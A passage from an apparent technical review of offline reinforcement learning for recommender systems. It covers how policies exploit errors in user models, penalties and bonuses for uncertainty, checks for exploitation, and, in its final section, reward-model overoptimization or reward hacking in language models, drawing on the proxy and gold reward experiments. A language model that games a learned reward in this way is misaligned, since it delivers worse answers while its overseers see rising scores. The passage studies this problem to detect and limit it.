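| DORL | 20.5 ± 2.7 | 0.767 | 26.7 | 0.379 | 11.9 ± 1.0 |
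| ROLeR | 33.2 ± 2.6 | 1.229 | 27.0 | 0.444 | 13.5 ± 1.5 |
| DARLR | 35.2 ± 2.8 | 1.260 | 27.4 | 0.487 | 13.8 ± 1.9 |
| Trained on true rewards | 36.7 ± 3.5 | 1.560 | 23.6 | 0.559 | 14.4 ± 2.0 |

On KuaiRec, ROLeR and DARLR earned far more reward per step than DORL in sessions of about the same length. Better reward estimates should produce this gain, which a bonus for staying in the session would not explain.

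The reward estimates account for only part of the 12.8-point gain from DORL to ROLeR. On KuaiRec, ROLeR also replaced DORL's averaging state tracker with a Transformer, which takes the order of items into account, and gave the policy fresh random item embeddings instead of those from the user model. DORL with both changes earned 24.4, about 4 points more than without them. ROLeR with only one of the changes earned 25.7 or 27.6, so how much the new estimates help depends on the rest of the system.

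Whether better estimates matter more than a better penalty depends on the dataset. On KuaiRec, with the neighbor-based estimates in place, the best penalty gave a reward of 33.2 and four alternatives gave between 30.8 and 31.6. All were well above 24.4, so the estimates mattered more than the choice of penalty. On KuaiRand, the same four alternatives gave between 10.7 and 12.7, and two of them did worse than DORL. On Coat, changing only the estimates or only the penalty gave 72.6, while changing both gave 76.2. KuaiRec's training logs cover 16% of the table, and those of the other three datasets cover 8% or less. Similar users are probably more informative when the logs are dense.

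*FlexRec* (2026), which trains a language model to rank items, found that filling in rewards from similar users or items worked much less well than predicting them with a learned reward model. Giving less weight to the reward model's uncertain predictions improved the rankings further.

The extra benefit of DARLR is less certain, because its lead over ROLeR is smaller than the spread on both datasets. When Zhang and colleagues combined DARLR's changing rewards with ROLeR's fixed penalty, the total on KuaiRec was 32.9. With fixed rewards and the changing penalty, it was 32.5. Both totals are slightly below ROLeR's.

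The true-reward policy is a strong reference point, although the papers call it an upper bound. It had the shortest sessions of the four policies on KuaiRec, and a full 30 recommendations at the same reward per step would have earned 46.8. DARLR collected 96% of the true-reward policy's total reward but only 81% of its reward per step, so DARLR's estimates still miss many of the videos people like most.

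The true-reward policy also had the highest MCD of the four on KuaiRec, at 0.56. Even with exact information about what each user would watch, it recommended more from the dominant categories than DORL did. Many users evidently like what is popular, so a high MCD is not in itself a fault, though it is a problem when it comes from a lack of data on other categories. ROLeR suggests keeping MCD below 0.5 because policies above that level tend to have short sessions, but this rule would reject the policy with the highest total reward.

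### A selector that learned from inflated rewards

In the DARLR paper, Zhang and colleagues tested different objectives for the selector. When it maximized only the predicted reward, the same signal that the recommender uses, the total reward on KuaiRec fell from 35.2 to 13.5. Adding the diversity term raised the total to only 15.8, while adding the similarity term instead raised it to 34.2.

Zhang and colleagues explain that the predicted reward does not show whether the reference users are representative. The estimate for an item is the average of the reference users' estimates, so the selector can increase its reward by choosing users with high estimates, whether or not they resemble the current user. Such exploitation of the user model would explain the size of the drop.

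Suppose the estimates for a video vary across 1,000 users, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The 20 highest estimates have a mean of about 1.23. If the selector picks users like these for every video, the whole catalog gets high estimates and the recommender can no longer distinguish good videos from bad ones. This is the optimizer's curse again, but the selection is over reference users instead of items.

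The paper does not report the simulated returns, which would confirm this explanation. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same risk in general terms: without new interaction, a higher modified return may come from the reward model's extrapolation instead of better performance. The full version of DARLR still includes the predicted reward in the selector's objective, so there is still an incentive to choose neighbors that inflate it, but the similarity term seems to outweigh this incentive.

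### Diffusion-based user models

A different way to improve the estimates is to replace DeepFM. R³S, the method in *Reward Balancing Revisited*, uses a diffusion model. In training, the method adds random noise to a logged reward in small steps until almost nothing of the reward remains. A neural network receives the noisy reward and the embeddings of the user and item, and learns to estimate the noise. To predict a new response, the model starts with pure noise and removes the estimated noise step by step. (In their work on energy-guided diffusion sampling, Chen, Wang and Yao use a diffusion model to represent the policy instead of the user.)

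Each random starting point gives a slightly different prediction. R³S averages several predictions to estimate the reward, then subtracts a multiple of their variance as a penalty. This avoids training several user models. Like DORL's penalty, however, this penalty can lower the reward for divisive videos that the model has learned well, because a well-trained diffusion model reproduces the natural variation in people's responses.

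R³S earned a total reward of 14.1 on KuaiRand, 78.2 on Coat and 69.2 on Yahoo!R3, slightly more than ROLeR on all three. Replacing its diffusion model with DeepFM lowered the total on Coat to 72.4, a larger drop than removing the diversity terms caused. On KuaiRand, removing the diversity terms caused the larger drop. Switching to DeepFM removes both the diffusion model's predictions and its variance penalty, so the experiment does not show which of them helped. The paper did not test R³S on KuaiRec, where ROLeR made its largest gain.

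### Rewarding uncertainty

All of these methods still penalize uncertainty in some form. Shi, Wang and Jing, in *Aggressive Exploration in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Better Recommendations* (2025), do the opposite. Their method, BRAVE, uses the same measure of uncertainty as DORL, the largest variance that any copy of the user model predicts, but adds it to the reward:

$$\tilde r(s,a)=\hat r(s,a)+\lambda\,U(s,a)$$

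The idea came from comparing the model's predictions with the test data. On both KuaiRec and KuaiRand, items that users liked tended to have a higher predicted variance than items they disliked. Shi and colleagues suggest that predictions are less uncertain for dislikes because the logs contain many short views and few long ones. They also argue that caution suits robots better than recommenders, because a poor video does a user little harm and people enjoy novelty. They think penalizing uncertainty keeps users in the feedback loops that the old recommender created.

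| KuaiRec method | Treatment of uncertainty | Cumulative reward | Reward per step | Session length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOPO | Subtracts it | 11.4 | 0.892 | 12.8 |
| MBPO | Ignores it | 12.0 | 0.770 | 15.6 |
| BRAVE | Adds it | 28.3 | 0.953 | 28.0 |

BRAVE also earned 13.3 on KuaiRand and 69.4 on Yahoo!R3, where the policy trained on true rewards earned 68.9. Shi and colleagues tried values of λ from −1 to 1. The best values were positive on both Kuaishou datasets, at 0.2 on KuaiRec and 0.02 on KuaiRand. Their results table does not include ROLeR and DARLR, which earned 33.2 and 35.2 on KuaiRec.

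The 1,000-video catalog illustrates the case for pessimism. Its highest-scoring rare video and highest-scoring popular video are both truly worth 0.5. Adding a bonus of one standard deviation raises the rare video's score from 1.25 to 1.55 and the popular video's from 0.66 to 0.71. If a popular video is truly worth 0.9, the bonus pushes it even further behind the overrated rare one.

Offline training collects no new user responses that could correct the model's errors. The policy explores only the simulation, and after deployment it keeps recommending the items on which the model was most likely to be wrong.

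BRAVE may have done well because the predicted variance contains information about the reward itself. People may watch anything from 40% to 220% of a video they like, but only 0% to 20% of one they dislike, so responses to liked videos vary more. If regularization has pulled the predicted averages too close together, the variance can help to separate them again. The bonus would then be a correction to the estimates rather than optimism about the unknown.

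That explanation works less well for KuaiRand, where the reward is a click. If an item's click rate is *p*, its reward has a variance of p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25. If the predicted variances are roughly right, the bonus with λ = 0.02 is at most 0.005, and adding 0.02 × p(1 − p) to *p* never changes which of two items ranks higher. Yet BRAVE's reward per step was 0.483, compared with MBPO's 0.431. The predicted variances may be badly wrong, or something else may differ between the two experiments. The MBPO figures match those in the DORL paper, so Shi and colleagues may not have rerun MBPO with their own code.

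Session length is another possible explanation. As with DORL's entropy term, a bonus on every recommendation should lengthen sessions, and a penalty should shorten them. The three KuaiRec results are in that order. Shi and colleagues instead attribute the longer sessions to more varied recommendations. Replacing the variance with a constant of the same average size would distinguish these explanations.

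### When optimism can work without new feedback

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, compared optimism and pessimism in the simplest offline problem. A learner has n_i past observations of each option *i* and must choose one option for good. It picks the highest value of

$$\hat\mu_i+\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n_i}}$$

where μ̂_i is the average observed reward. A negative α is pessimistic, a positive one is optimistic, and zero ignores uncertainty. Over a wide range of α, all three have nearly the best possible worst-case performance. The worst case therefore gives no reason to prefer pessimism.

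Pessimism and optimism suit different logs. Suppose the old recommender showed some videos thousands of times and each of the others once. Pessimism works if at least one of the frequently shown videos is good. Optimism works if the frequently shown videos include all the bad ones, because a video shown only once is then likely to be good. This condition is demanding because the old recommender must have shown the bad videos often and the good ones rarely.

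When a random five of ten options are well observed, Xiao and colleagues' formula gives pessimism the better performance bound at least 99.6% of the time. With two options, that minimum falls to 50%. In their simulations, pessimism also did better more often as the number of options grew. These results treat the options as unrelated, whereas a user model can learn about one video from data on another.

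Most platforms try to show people things they will like, so their logs should usually contain plenty of data on at least some good items, which favors pessimism. Optimism makes more sense if the old recommender was poor, or if a platform has just added many promising items that it has hardly shown.

Optimism can also work, even without new data in training, if the policy can react to real responses after deployment. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a choice between two options, repeated over 100 steps. In the logs, the first option succeeds half the time and the second was never tried. A strongly pessimistic policy always chooses the first and averages 50 successes. Another policy tries the second option ten times, then commits to whichever seems better. It averages about 80 successes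 if the second option succeeds 80% of the time, a gain of about 30, and about 47 if the second option succeeds only 20% of the time, a loss of about 3.

The NEUBAY method neither rewards nor penalizes uncertainty. It trains an ensemble of 100 models and uses a single model for each entire simulated run, so the policy encounters many plausible environments and learns to infer which one it is in. Across 33 robot-control datasets, NEUBAY was among the best methods on 5 of the 11 with low-quality data, 5 of the 7 with medium-quality data and moderate coverage, and only 3 of the 15 with narrow coverage. Adding an uncertainty penalty raised its score on one of the narrow-coverage datasets from 54 to 106.

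A policy cannot learn this behavior in the usual recommender pipeline, because the pipeline averages the ensemble into a single table. An uncertain video earns the same predicted reward every time a given simulated user watches it, so the policy never has to adjust after a video earns less than expected. Using a different copy of the user model for each session would fix this in principle. But a session has only 30 recommendations, so the policy can make far fewer trials than a robot with up to 1,000 steps.

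### Newer systems stay closer to the logs

Several recommenders from 2026 limit how far the policy can move from logged behavior. *Affective Music Recommendation* (2026) begins with a copy of the policy already in use. It finds songs that listeners responded to badly, chooses better replacements with a user model, and trains the policy to prefer them, with a penalty for straying from the original. *Recommendation World Models for Future-State Control* (2026) considers only small changes to the list that a recommender would have shown. *Learning to Allocate Incentives for Incentivized Advertising via Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) simulates only one step when its predictions rely on request details that would be unknown for future requests. Like MOPO's short rollouts, single-step simulation keeps errors from building up but doesn't correct the first prediction.

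Other systems rely more heavily on the user model. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) uses a frozen user model to score several candidate items against the same user history. If the model overestimates the user's engagement in general, the error cancels when the scores are compared because it affects every candidate equally. Errors specific to one item remain, and these are the errors a policy exploits.

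*Beyond Temporal Proximity* improves a different part of the simulation by inferring the rules that make users leave. Errors in predicting when users will leave can reduce a policy's reward as much as errors in predicting what they like. On KuaiRand, inferring these rules substantially increased the total reward compared with a plain actor-critic policy.

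## Checking whether a trained policy has exploited the user model

Pessimism, diversity terms and better reward estimates all make exploitation less likely, but none rules it out. Researchers cannot detect exploitation from the simulated return alone, because the return rises whether the policy is finding good videos or overrated ones. They need evidence that was not used in training.

### 1. Keep random-exposure data out of training

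A platform that shows some items at random should not train its user model on the responses to those items. It should split these responses by user into two sets, one for choosing settings and checkpoints and one for measuring the final result.

Researchers can use these responses to test a policy without another model, by comparing the average click rate on the pairs the policy chose with the user model's predictions for the same pairs. Suppose a policy makes 30 recommendations to each of KuaiRand's 27,285 test users, or 818,550 user-video pairs. The random data cover about 0.57% of all pairs, so they should include roughly 4,700 of the pairs the policy chose. The average click rate on those 4,700 pairs would have a standard error of about 0.007. The same test would have about 1,600 ratings on Yahoo!R3 and 460 on Coat.

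If the policy has exploited the user model, the model will overestimate the click rate much more on the pairs the policy chose than on random pairs. Suppose the model predicts a click rate of 0.60 for the chosen pairs and the real rate is 0.40, while for random pairs it predicts 0.30 and the real rate is 0.28. The policy has then selected pairs that the model overrates. A large gap on both sets would instead suggest a general bias, such as positivity bias in the logs.

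The chosen pairs can also do worse than predicted if the policy favors videos that were topical when the platform collected the logs but have since gone stale. And, as explained earlier, responses to random videos cannot reveal boredom.

### 2. Fit a separate evaluation model

To estimate the return of whole sessions, researchers need a response to every recommendation, so they fit a second model to users' responses to random recommendations. This second model should differ from the user model in design as well as data, because two models of the same type can make the same mistakes.

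The evaluation model needs checking too. *Autonomous Information Seeking* (2026), a roadmap for recommenders that act as agents, argues that researchers should evaluate simulators and not just use them. It suggests testing calibration, comparing simulated and real distributions, and probing particular behaviors. The framework in *RL4RS* likewise evaluates a simulated environment separately from the policies inside it.

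A policy that has exploited the user model will have a much lower return under the evaluation model than under the user model. But a gap can also appear because one model predicts higher returns overall. Researchers can correct for this by measuring the gap for a policy that picks items at random and subtracting it. A harder problem is that an evaluation model trained on little data predicts values close to the average, so it underestimates excellent recommendations. A good policy would then look like an exploitative one, and the direct comparison in step 1 is the best way to tell them apart.

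To help identify which errors a policy exploits, researchers can also train one on a user model fitted to half the logs and test it on a copy fitted to the other half. If the return drops sharply on the copy, the policy was exploiting random noise. If the return drops only under the evaluation model, the likely cause is exposure bias, which both halves share.

Results can depend on the simulator. *SimRec* (2026), which trains a shopping assistant through simulated conversations, tried three language models as the user. Replacing Qwen3.6-Plus with Kimi-K2.6 raised the share of relevant items in the top 100 by 0.78 percentage points but lowered the accuracy of the top recommendation by 1.66 points. GLM-5.1 improved both. Good scores on two different evaluation models are therefore more convincing than a very high score on one.

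### 3. Plot both returns at every checkpoint

The following numbers are invented to illustrate exploitation. Every session lasts 30 recommendations, so session length plays no part.

| Training round | Simulated return | Evaluation return | Gap | Median logged views of chosen videos | Average uncertainty of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.0 | 14.4 | 0.6 | 900 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 19.2 | 17.8 | 1.4 | 1,100 | 0.05 |
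| 40 | 22.0 | 19.1 | 2.9 | 800 | 0.06 |
| 60 | 24.3 | 18.6 | 5.7 | 310 | 0.10 |
| 80 | 26.5 | 16.9 | 9.6 | 90 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 28.1 | 15.2 | 12.9 | 40 | 0.22 |

The simulated and evaluation returns both rise until round 40, so the policy is learning something useful. After that, the simulated return gains another 6.1 while the evaluation return loses 3.9. If each return is an average over 100 sessions, and the standard deviation between sessions is 4, each average has a standard error of 0.4, so the loss is far too large to be chance.

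The untrained policy chooses almost at random, so its 0.6-point gap reflects a general overestimate. The other 12.3 points of the final gap appeared during training. The researchers should keep the policy from round 40 and measure its return again on the second part of the random data, to allow for the optimizer's curse.

Unstable training can also make the evaluation return fall, but the simulated return would usually fall with it. The evaluation return may also fall because the evaluation model undervalues rare videos, in which case the policy may still be improving. Even if both returns rise, the policy may be exploiting the user model, since both models may overrate the same videos.

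Without a plot of training progress, a reader sees only the final score. *Addressing Challenges in Reinforcement Learning for Recommender Systems with Conservative Objectives* (2023) recommends that researchers report training progress alongside results tables so that they can detect instability before a policy reaches real users.

### 4. Inspect the items the policy chooses

The last two columns of the table show a warning sign that can be detected without random data. In round 40, the policy typically chooses a video with 800 logged views. By round 100, it typically chooses one with 40, and the average uncertainty of the predictions has almost quadrupled. The policy is moving to videos for which the user model has little data.

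A policy can also shift toward rare videos for good reasons. The old recommender may have neglected some excellent ones, and a diversity term such as DORL's can, by design, lead a policy away from popular items. Users' responses to randomly shown videos can distinguish these cases from exploitation. Each rare video may have only a few such responses, but researchers can pool them across all the rare videos that the policy chose.

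Deffayet, Thonet and colleagues (2023) suggest a related test in *Offline Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning-based Recommendation*. Researchers restrict the policy to items that the logs cover well and estimate its return there, where predictions are fairly reliable. A policy that mostly picks these items anyway and earns a high return on them is probably a real improvement. Researchers can probably discard a policy that often picks other items and also does poorly when restricted to these. The difficulty is deciding how much data counts as good coverage.

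Neither check would catch the niche video that the platform showed mostly to fans, because it could have thousands of logged views and a confident prediction.

### 5. Vary the exit rule

Even a policy whose rewards were predicted accurately may have exploited the exit rule. To check, researchers can run the trained policy with shorter and longer windows, with finer category labels, and with no exit rule. For example, a policy that rotates through five categories can reach the 30-step limit with a window of four, but with a window of five, every session ends at the sixth recommendation.

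Such a collapse shows that the policy learned one particular rule, not a general preference for variety. A smaller decline is weaker evidence of this, because a stricter rule shortens almost any policy's sessions. Researchers should therefore also train a policy under the new rule, to see what return is possible, and check whether the ranking of methods changes. Deffayet and colleagues recommend testing a method in many different simulated settings, to reduce the influence of any one simulator's design.

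### 6. Run a small live test with a stopping rule

A policy that passes these checks is ready for a small test on real users. The platform randomly assigns equal numbers of people to the new policy and the current one. If each group has 5,000 people, and each person's average watch ratio varies with a standard deviation of 0.3, the difference between the group means has a standard error of 0.006. The platform can therefore detect a fall of 0.02.

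The platform should decide before the test what result would end it. If it checks the results ten times and stops whenever a difference is significant at the 5% level, it has about a 19% chance of finding a difference between equally good policies. Requiring significance at the 0.5% level on each of the ten checks keeps that chance below 5%.

If the new policy exploits the user model, live responses to it would be much worse than the model predicted, while responses to the current policy would match their predictions. The same pattern could appear if people need time to get used to different recommendations, and Deffayet and colleagues point out that a platform's business rules can also bias a live test. A third group of users, given a policy trained on the same user model with a different uncertainty penalty, would help separate exploitation from a general reaction to change.

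Comparing the live result with the simulators' predictions also shows how far to trust the simulators next time. In the *UserArena* comparison, all eight simulators predicted the right winner, but most were far off on the size of the difference. This is weak evidence that simulators can rank policies correctly, because it comes from only one pair of policies.

### Shared errors between training and test models

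Among the published experiments, those on KuaiRec best meet the same standard, because the test environment uses recorded watch ratios for almost every user-video pair. A policy that recommends an overrated video receives the recorded watch ratio as its reward, so errors in the user model cannot inflate the test reward.

According to the ROLeR paper, however, the test rewards for KuaiRand, Coat and Yahoo!R3 come from DeepFM models fitted to the test data, the same reward functions used for DORL. Most of the compared policies also trained on a DeepFM user model.

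The two models learn from different responses, so they should not share random noise. Random exposure also removes most of the exposure bias from the test model. But the models can still make the same errors because they share a design. If DeepFM cannot represent some pattern in people's tastes, neither version will capture it. When a user has few responses, regularization pulls both predictions toward what similar users liked. This effect matters most on Yahoo!R3 and Coat, where the test models have only 10 and 16 random ratings per user.

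We can estimate how much exploitation a shared error would hide. In the 1,000-video catalog, the policy picks a rare video with a predicted watch ratio of 1.25 and a true one of 0.5. Suppose half the variance of the user model's errors comes from its design, and the test model shares that half. On average, the test model will overrate this video by about 0.38, half of the user model's error of 0.75. It will predict a watch ratio of about 0.88, so the researchers will see only half of the inflation.

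ROLeR's rewards come mainly from averages over similar users, so it should share fewer of these errors than methods that train directly on DeepFM's predictions. It still earned the highest total of the methods compared on all three datasets, apart from the policy trained on the test rewards, so shared errors are unlikely to explain its lead. They are a bigger concern when researchers compare a policy's score with the best possible score, because the best possible score also comes from the DeepFM test model.

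### Averages over the whole of training

The published scores for DORL and ROLeR are averages over 200 training rounds, and averaging can reverse the ranking of the final policies. Suppose one policy's score rises steadily from 5 to 25 over the first 100 rounds, another's rises steadily from 5 to 21 over the first ten, and both then stay constant. Their averages are 20.0 and 20.6, so the worse final policy has the higher published score.

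Averaging over checkpoints also hides the main sign of exploitation. In the invented run above, the evaluation return falls from a peak of 19.1 to a final 15.2, but the average over the six checkpoints is 17.0, which doesn't show the drop.

Both papers plot test returns over training. In the ROLeR paper's curves for KuaiRec, the sessions of DORL, CIRS and ROLeR all approached the 30-step limit, although the averages for DORL and ROLeR were only about 27. ROLeR's sessions already lasted 20 steps after the first round. Most other model-based methods, including MBPO and IPS, still had difficulty reaching the limit. DORL's longer sessions in these experiments therefore did not result only from faster learning. But neither paper plots the simulated return, so readers cannot see whether it kept rising after the test return stopped rising.

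### Settings tuned in the test environment

Because Gao and colleagues tuned the methods in the test environments, luck may have inflated the best scores. If DORL's 121 combinations of settings were equally good and their results varied independently, the best score would be about 2.6 standard deviations too high. If the standard deviation between training runs were 0.4, for example, luck would add about 1.0 to the best score, slightly more than DORL's 0.9 lead over the unpenalized policy on KuaiRand.

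The real inflation is probably smaller, because nearby settings tend to give similar results and the researchers tuned the other methods too. DORL's lead of 8.5 on KuaiRec is also too large for this inflation to explain. ROLeR seems less sensitive to tuning. Its total usually changed by less than 2 across a wide range of neighbor counts, and it beat DORL at every count tested on all four datasets.

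Researchers could avoid the problem on KuaiRec by tuning on half of the 1,411 test users and reporting results for the other half.

### Results that depend on session length

DORL loses its lead under the shortest window, which suggests that the category exit rule strongly affects the rankings. A rough calculation for KuaiRec suggests the same. If every method kept its published reward per step for a full 30 recommendations, MOPO would earn 26.8, the unpenalized policy 23.1 and DORL 23.0. Longer sessions would use up each user's favorite videos, so the real totals would be lower, but the order could easily change.

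On Coat and Yahoo!R3, every method in the ROLeR paper reached the 30-step limit in every session, which the paper attributes to less overlap between the items' categories. Session length therefore can't distinguish the methods, and these two datasets test only how well a policy chooses items.

| Method | Coat reward | Yahoo!R3 reward |
|---|---|---|
| UCB | 73.7 | 66.8 |
| MBPO, no penalty | 71.2 | 64.6 |
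| MOPO, uncertainty penalty | 71.2 | 65.5 |
| DORL | 71.4 | 66.4 |
| ROLeR | 76.2 | 68.4 |

UCB does no planning and favors uncertain items, yet it earned slightly more than DORL on both Coat and Yahoo!R3. The uncertainty penalty made no difference on Coat and added only 0.9 on Yahoo!R3, less than the spread of about 2 in the results. Either the unpenalized policy was not exploiting the user model much, or the penalty and the DeepFM test model both failed to detect it. The direct comparison with random ratings could help decide between these explanations.

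### The critique of next-item tests

Most of the earlier literature used a weaker test. Deffayet and colleagues surveyed 39 papers from major conferences between 2017 and 2022 that used reinforcement learning to recommend sequences of items. Of the 24 with offline evaluation, 22 used *next-item prediction*, in which a method scores well if it gives a high rank to the item the user interacted with next in the logs. The other 15 papers tested their methods only on live platforms or in simulators.

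Deffayet and colleagues argue that this test cannot reveal the benefits of reinforcement learning. The logged session stays the same whatever the policy recommends, so a policy gets no credit for making later recommendations more enjoyable. The test also rewards a policy for imitating the old recommender, and lowers its score if it finds a better item than the one in the logs.

Their third objection is that the test can miss exploitation. Suppose a policy ranks an overrated video first and the logged video second for every user. Its hit rate in the top five is 100%, but a platform that shows one video at a time would show every user the overrated one. The test measures the rank of an item that has data but does not evaluate the item the policy would recommend. The risk grows with the number of items, since only one has to be badly overrated.

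These objections do not apply directly to the simulated sessions used for DORL and ROLeR, where each recommendation affects what happens next. Deffayet and colleagues accept simulators as an alternative but warn that simulated results may not carry over to real users.

The critique did not explain why papers had reported that reinforcement learning improved next-item prediction. *On the Unexpected Effectiveness of Reinforcement Learning for Sequential Recommendation* (Labarca, Parra and Toro Icarte, 2024) proved that there is no theoretical reason to expect this. A policy with the best possible long-term return can score arbitrarily worse than a supervised model on next-item prediction, and it can never beat the best supervised model on the same data.

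They then studied SQN, which adds a reinforcement learning objective to a supervised recommender. On purchases from RetailRocket, an online shopping dataset, this objective raised the top-five hit rate from 0.160 to 0.192. Replacing it with the simple task of predicting how many items the user had already interacted with gave 0.198. The improvement evidently came from a better representation of the user's history, not from planning ahead.

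In a second reply, *Reassessing the Effectiveness of Reinforcement Learning based Recommender Systems for Sequential Recommendation*, Rajapakse and Jannach question whether there was an improvement at all. They reproduced the published SQN results, then compared SQN with carefully tuned older methods. On RetailRocket purchases, the two versions of SQN had top-five hit rates of 0.238 and 0.655, while the supervised model GRU4Rec reached 0.781. On purchases from another shopping dataset, Yoochoose, a simple nearest-neighbor method beat them all. They also found that papers used inconsistent test procedures and sometimes relied on unreliable third-party versions of older methods. The strong results of plain policies in the EasyRL4Rec library suggest that weak baselines are a risk for simulated sessions too.

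In the doctoral thesis *Taming the Dynamics of Recommender Systems*, Deffayet (2024) concludes that there is "no silver bullet" and recommends combining several kinds of evaluation. Deffayet sees offline tests mainly as a way to avoid wasting effort on obviously bad models, and thinks live tests are necessary at some point. Deffayet also argues that simulators are unlikely ever to reproduce a real platform realistically, but are useful because they let researchers change one assumption at a time and see how a method responds, which is the purpose of varying the exit rule.

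### Estimating the return from logs

Off-policy estimators use logged data to predict how a new policy would perform. IPS and doubly robust estimators work here much as they do in correcting exposure bias. The *direct method* averages a model's predictions for the items that the new policy would choose. If that model is the user model from training, the result is the simulated return again, with the same errors.

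IPS needs no user model, but its high variance becomes extreme over whole sessions. If the old recommender picked uniformly at random from 1,000 videos and the new policy always picks one specific video at each step, a logged session matches the new policy's first three recommendations about once in a billion times. Estimated propensities may also be wrong.

Deffayet and colleagues add that the errors in training and evaluation may be correlated. Suppose the logs contain 1,000 random recommendations from a catalog of 1,000 videos, all with a true click rate of 50%. The video with the most clicks will typically have four. For a policy that always recommends this video, each of those clicks has a weight of 1,000, so the IPS estimate of the click rate is 4,000 / 1,000, or 400%. Training to maximize the estimate will produce this policy, and evaluating it on the same logs will give 400% again.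 Self-normalized weights would limit the estimate to 100%, which is still twice the true rate.

With fresh logs, the estimate for that video would be 50% on average. Researchers should therefore never evaluate a policy on the responses that trained it. But fresh logs from the same recommender do not correct wrong propensities, which would distort training and evaluation in the same direction.

An estimator's reliability can be tested in a simulator, where the true value of each policy is known. *Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning* (2025) trained 210 policies in a simulator, using seven logging policies and 30 random seeds for each. It then used the direct method, IPS and a doubly robust estimator to judge whether each new policy was better than the logging policy. It counted false approvals, where the new policy was no better, and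 false rejections, where it was better. For a platform worried about exploitation, false approvals matter more, because a false rejection only means missing an improvement.

### Live comparisons of cautious and unpenalized policies

Neither the DORL paper nor the ROLeR paper reports a live experiment. The closest thing to a live test of pessimism is the 2018 Virtual Taobao experiment, in which the policy trained with the action norm constraint consistently produced more sales than the unconstrained policy trained in the same simulator.

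That result supports caution in general, but it is weak evidence about the penalties in later work, because the constraint ignored the simulator's uncertainty. The actions also controlled a ranking formula instead of choosing individual items, so the experiment could not show whether a penalty concentrates recommendations on popular products. A live comparison of MOPO, DORL and an unpenalized policy, all trained on the same user model, would test both the penalty's benefit and this side effect.

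## The parallel with reward-model overoptimization in language models

A similar problem occurs in language models, where researchers have measured it more directly than in recommenders. Developers train a language model to score well on a learned model of what people prefer. The score rises throughout training, but after a certain point the answers get worse. Researchers call this *overoptimization* or *reward hacking*.

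### From human comparisons to a score

Developers begin with a model that has learned to predict text, then fine-tune it on example answers written by people. The result is the starting model. Next, people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A *reward model*, usually another language model that outputs a single number, learns to predict their choices. In the standard version, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B depends on the difference between the scores:

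$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If A scores one point higher than B, the reward model predicts that people will pick A about 73% of the time.

Developers can use the scores in two ways. *Best-of-n sampling* draws *n* answers from the starting model and keeps the one with the highest score. This is the simplest case of the optimizer's curse, because it picks the highest of *n* estimates. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself to make high-scoring answers more likely.

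### The gold-model experiments

Tracking the true quality of answers throughout training would take an enormous number of human judgments, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of human judges. (This is Leo Gao, not the Gao of the DORL and CIRS papers.) Their "gold" model had 6 billion parameters and labeled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers used 90% of the labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against a proxy and scored its answers with both the proxy and the gold model.

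One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, the one that scored highest on a small proxy was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold-model score of 0.48. Among 100 answers, the one that scored highest on the proxy was a muddled sentence about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold-model score of −0.34.

Averaged over many prompts, the gold score rises and then falls as the language model moves away from its starting point. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measure this movement with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which DORL also uses. Here it compares the optimized policy π with the starting policy, and the distance *d* is its square root:

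$$d=\sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{start}})}$$

For best-of-n sampling, the divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is 5.9 for the best of 1,000 answers and 10.0 for the best of 60,000. The gold scores fit two simple formulas:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The starting model has a score of zero, and each method has its own α and β. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to *n* = 60,000.

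To see the shape of the reinforcement learning curve, take α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, which are invented values. The slope of the curve is α − β log *d* − β. It reaches zero at

$$d = e^{\alpha/\beta-1} = e^{1.5} \approx 4.5$$

where the gold score is β*d*, or 0.90. Proxy scores have no formula that fits well, but they eventually grow roughly in proportion to *d*, so the table assumes a proxy score of 0.6*d*.

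| Distance *d* | KL divergence | Proxy score | Gold score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.20 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| 4.5 | 20 | 2.70 | 0.90 | 1.80 |
| 8 | 64 | 4.80 | 0.67 | 4.13 |
| 12 | 144 | 7.20 | 0.04 | 7.16 |

At a distance of 12, the language model is barely better than when it started, although its proxy score has never stopped rising.

Larger proxies gave higher gold scores. More training data also helped, but proxies with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold scores at nearly the same distance, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores.

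The gold model is an imperfect substitute for people. The best of 30,000 answers to the riddle was "A pothole" with a long explanation, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge. The experiment doesn't count this as an error, because the gold model defines what counts as good. But the gold model and the proxies all use the GPT-3 architecture, and any mistake they share never appears as overoptimization. Recommender experiments that train on one DeepFM model and test on another also miss mistakes that the two models share.

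### Why the gold score falls

Part of the gap between proxy and gold scores comes from ordinary noise. Suppose the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that scores two points above average on the proxy can then be expected to score only one point above average on the gold model. Such noise makes optimization less effective, but a higher proxy score still means a higher expected gold score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton therefore attribute the fall in gold score mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model might keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

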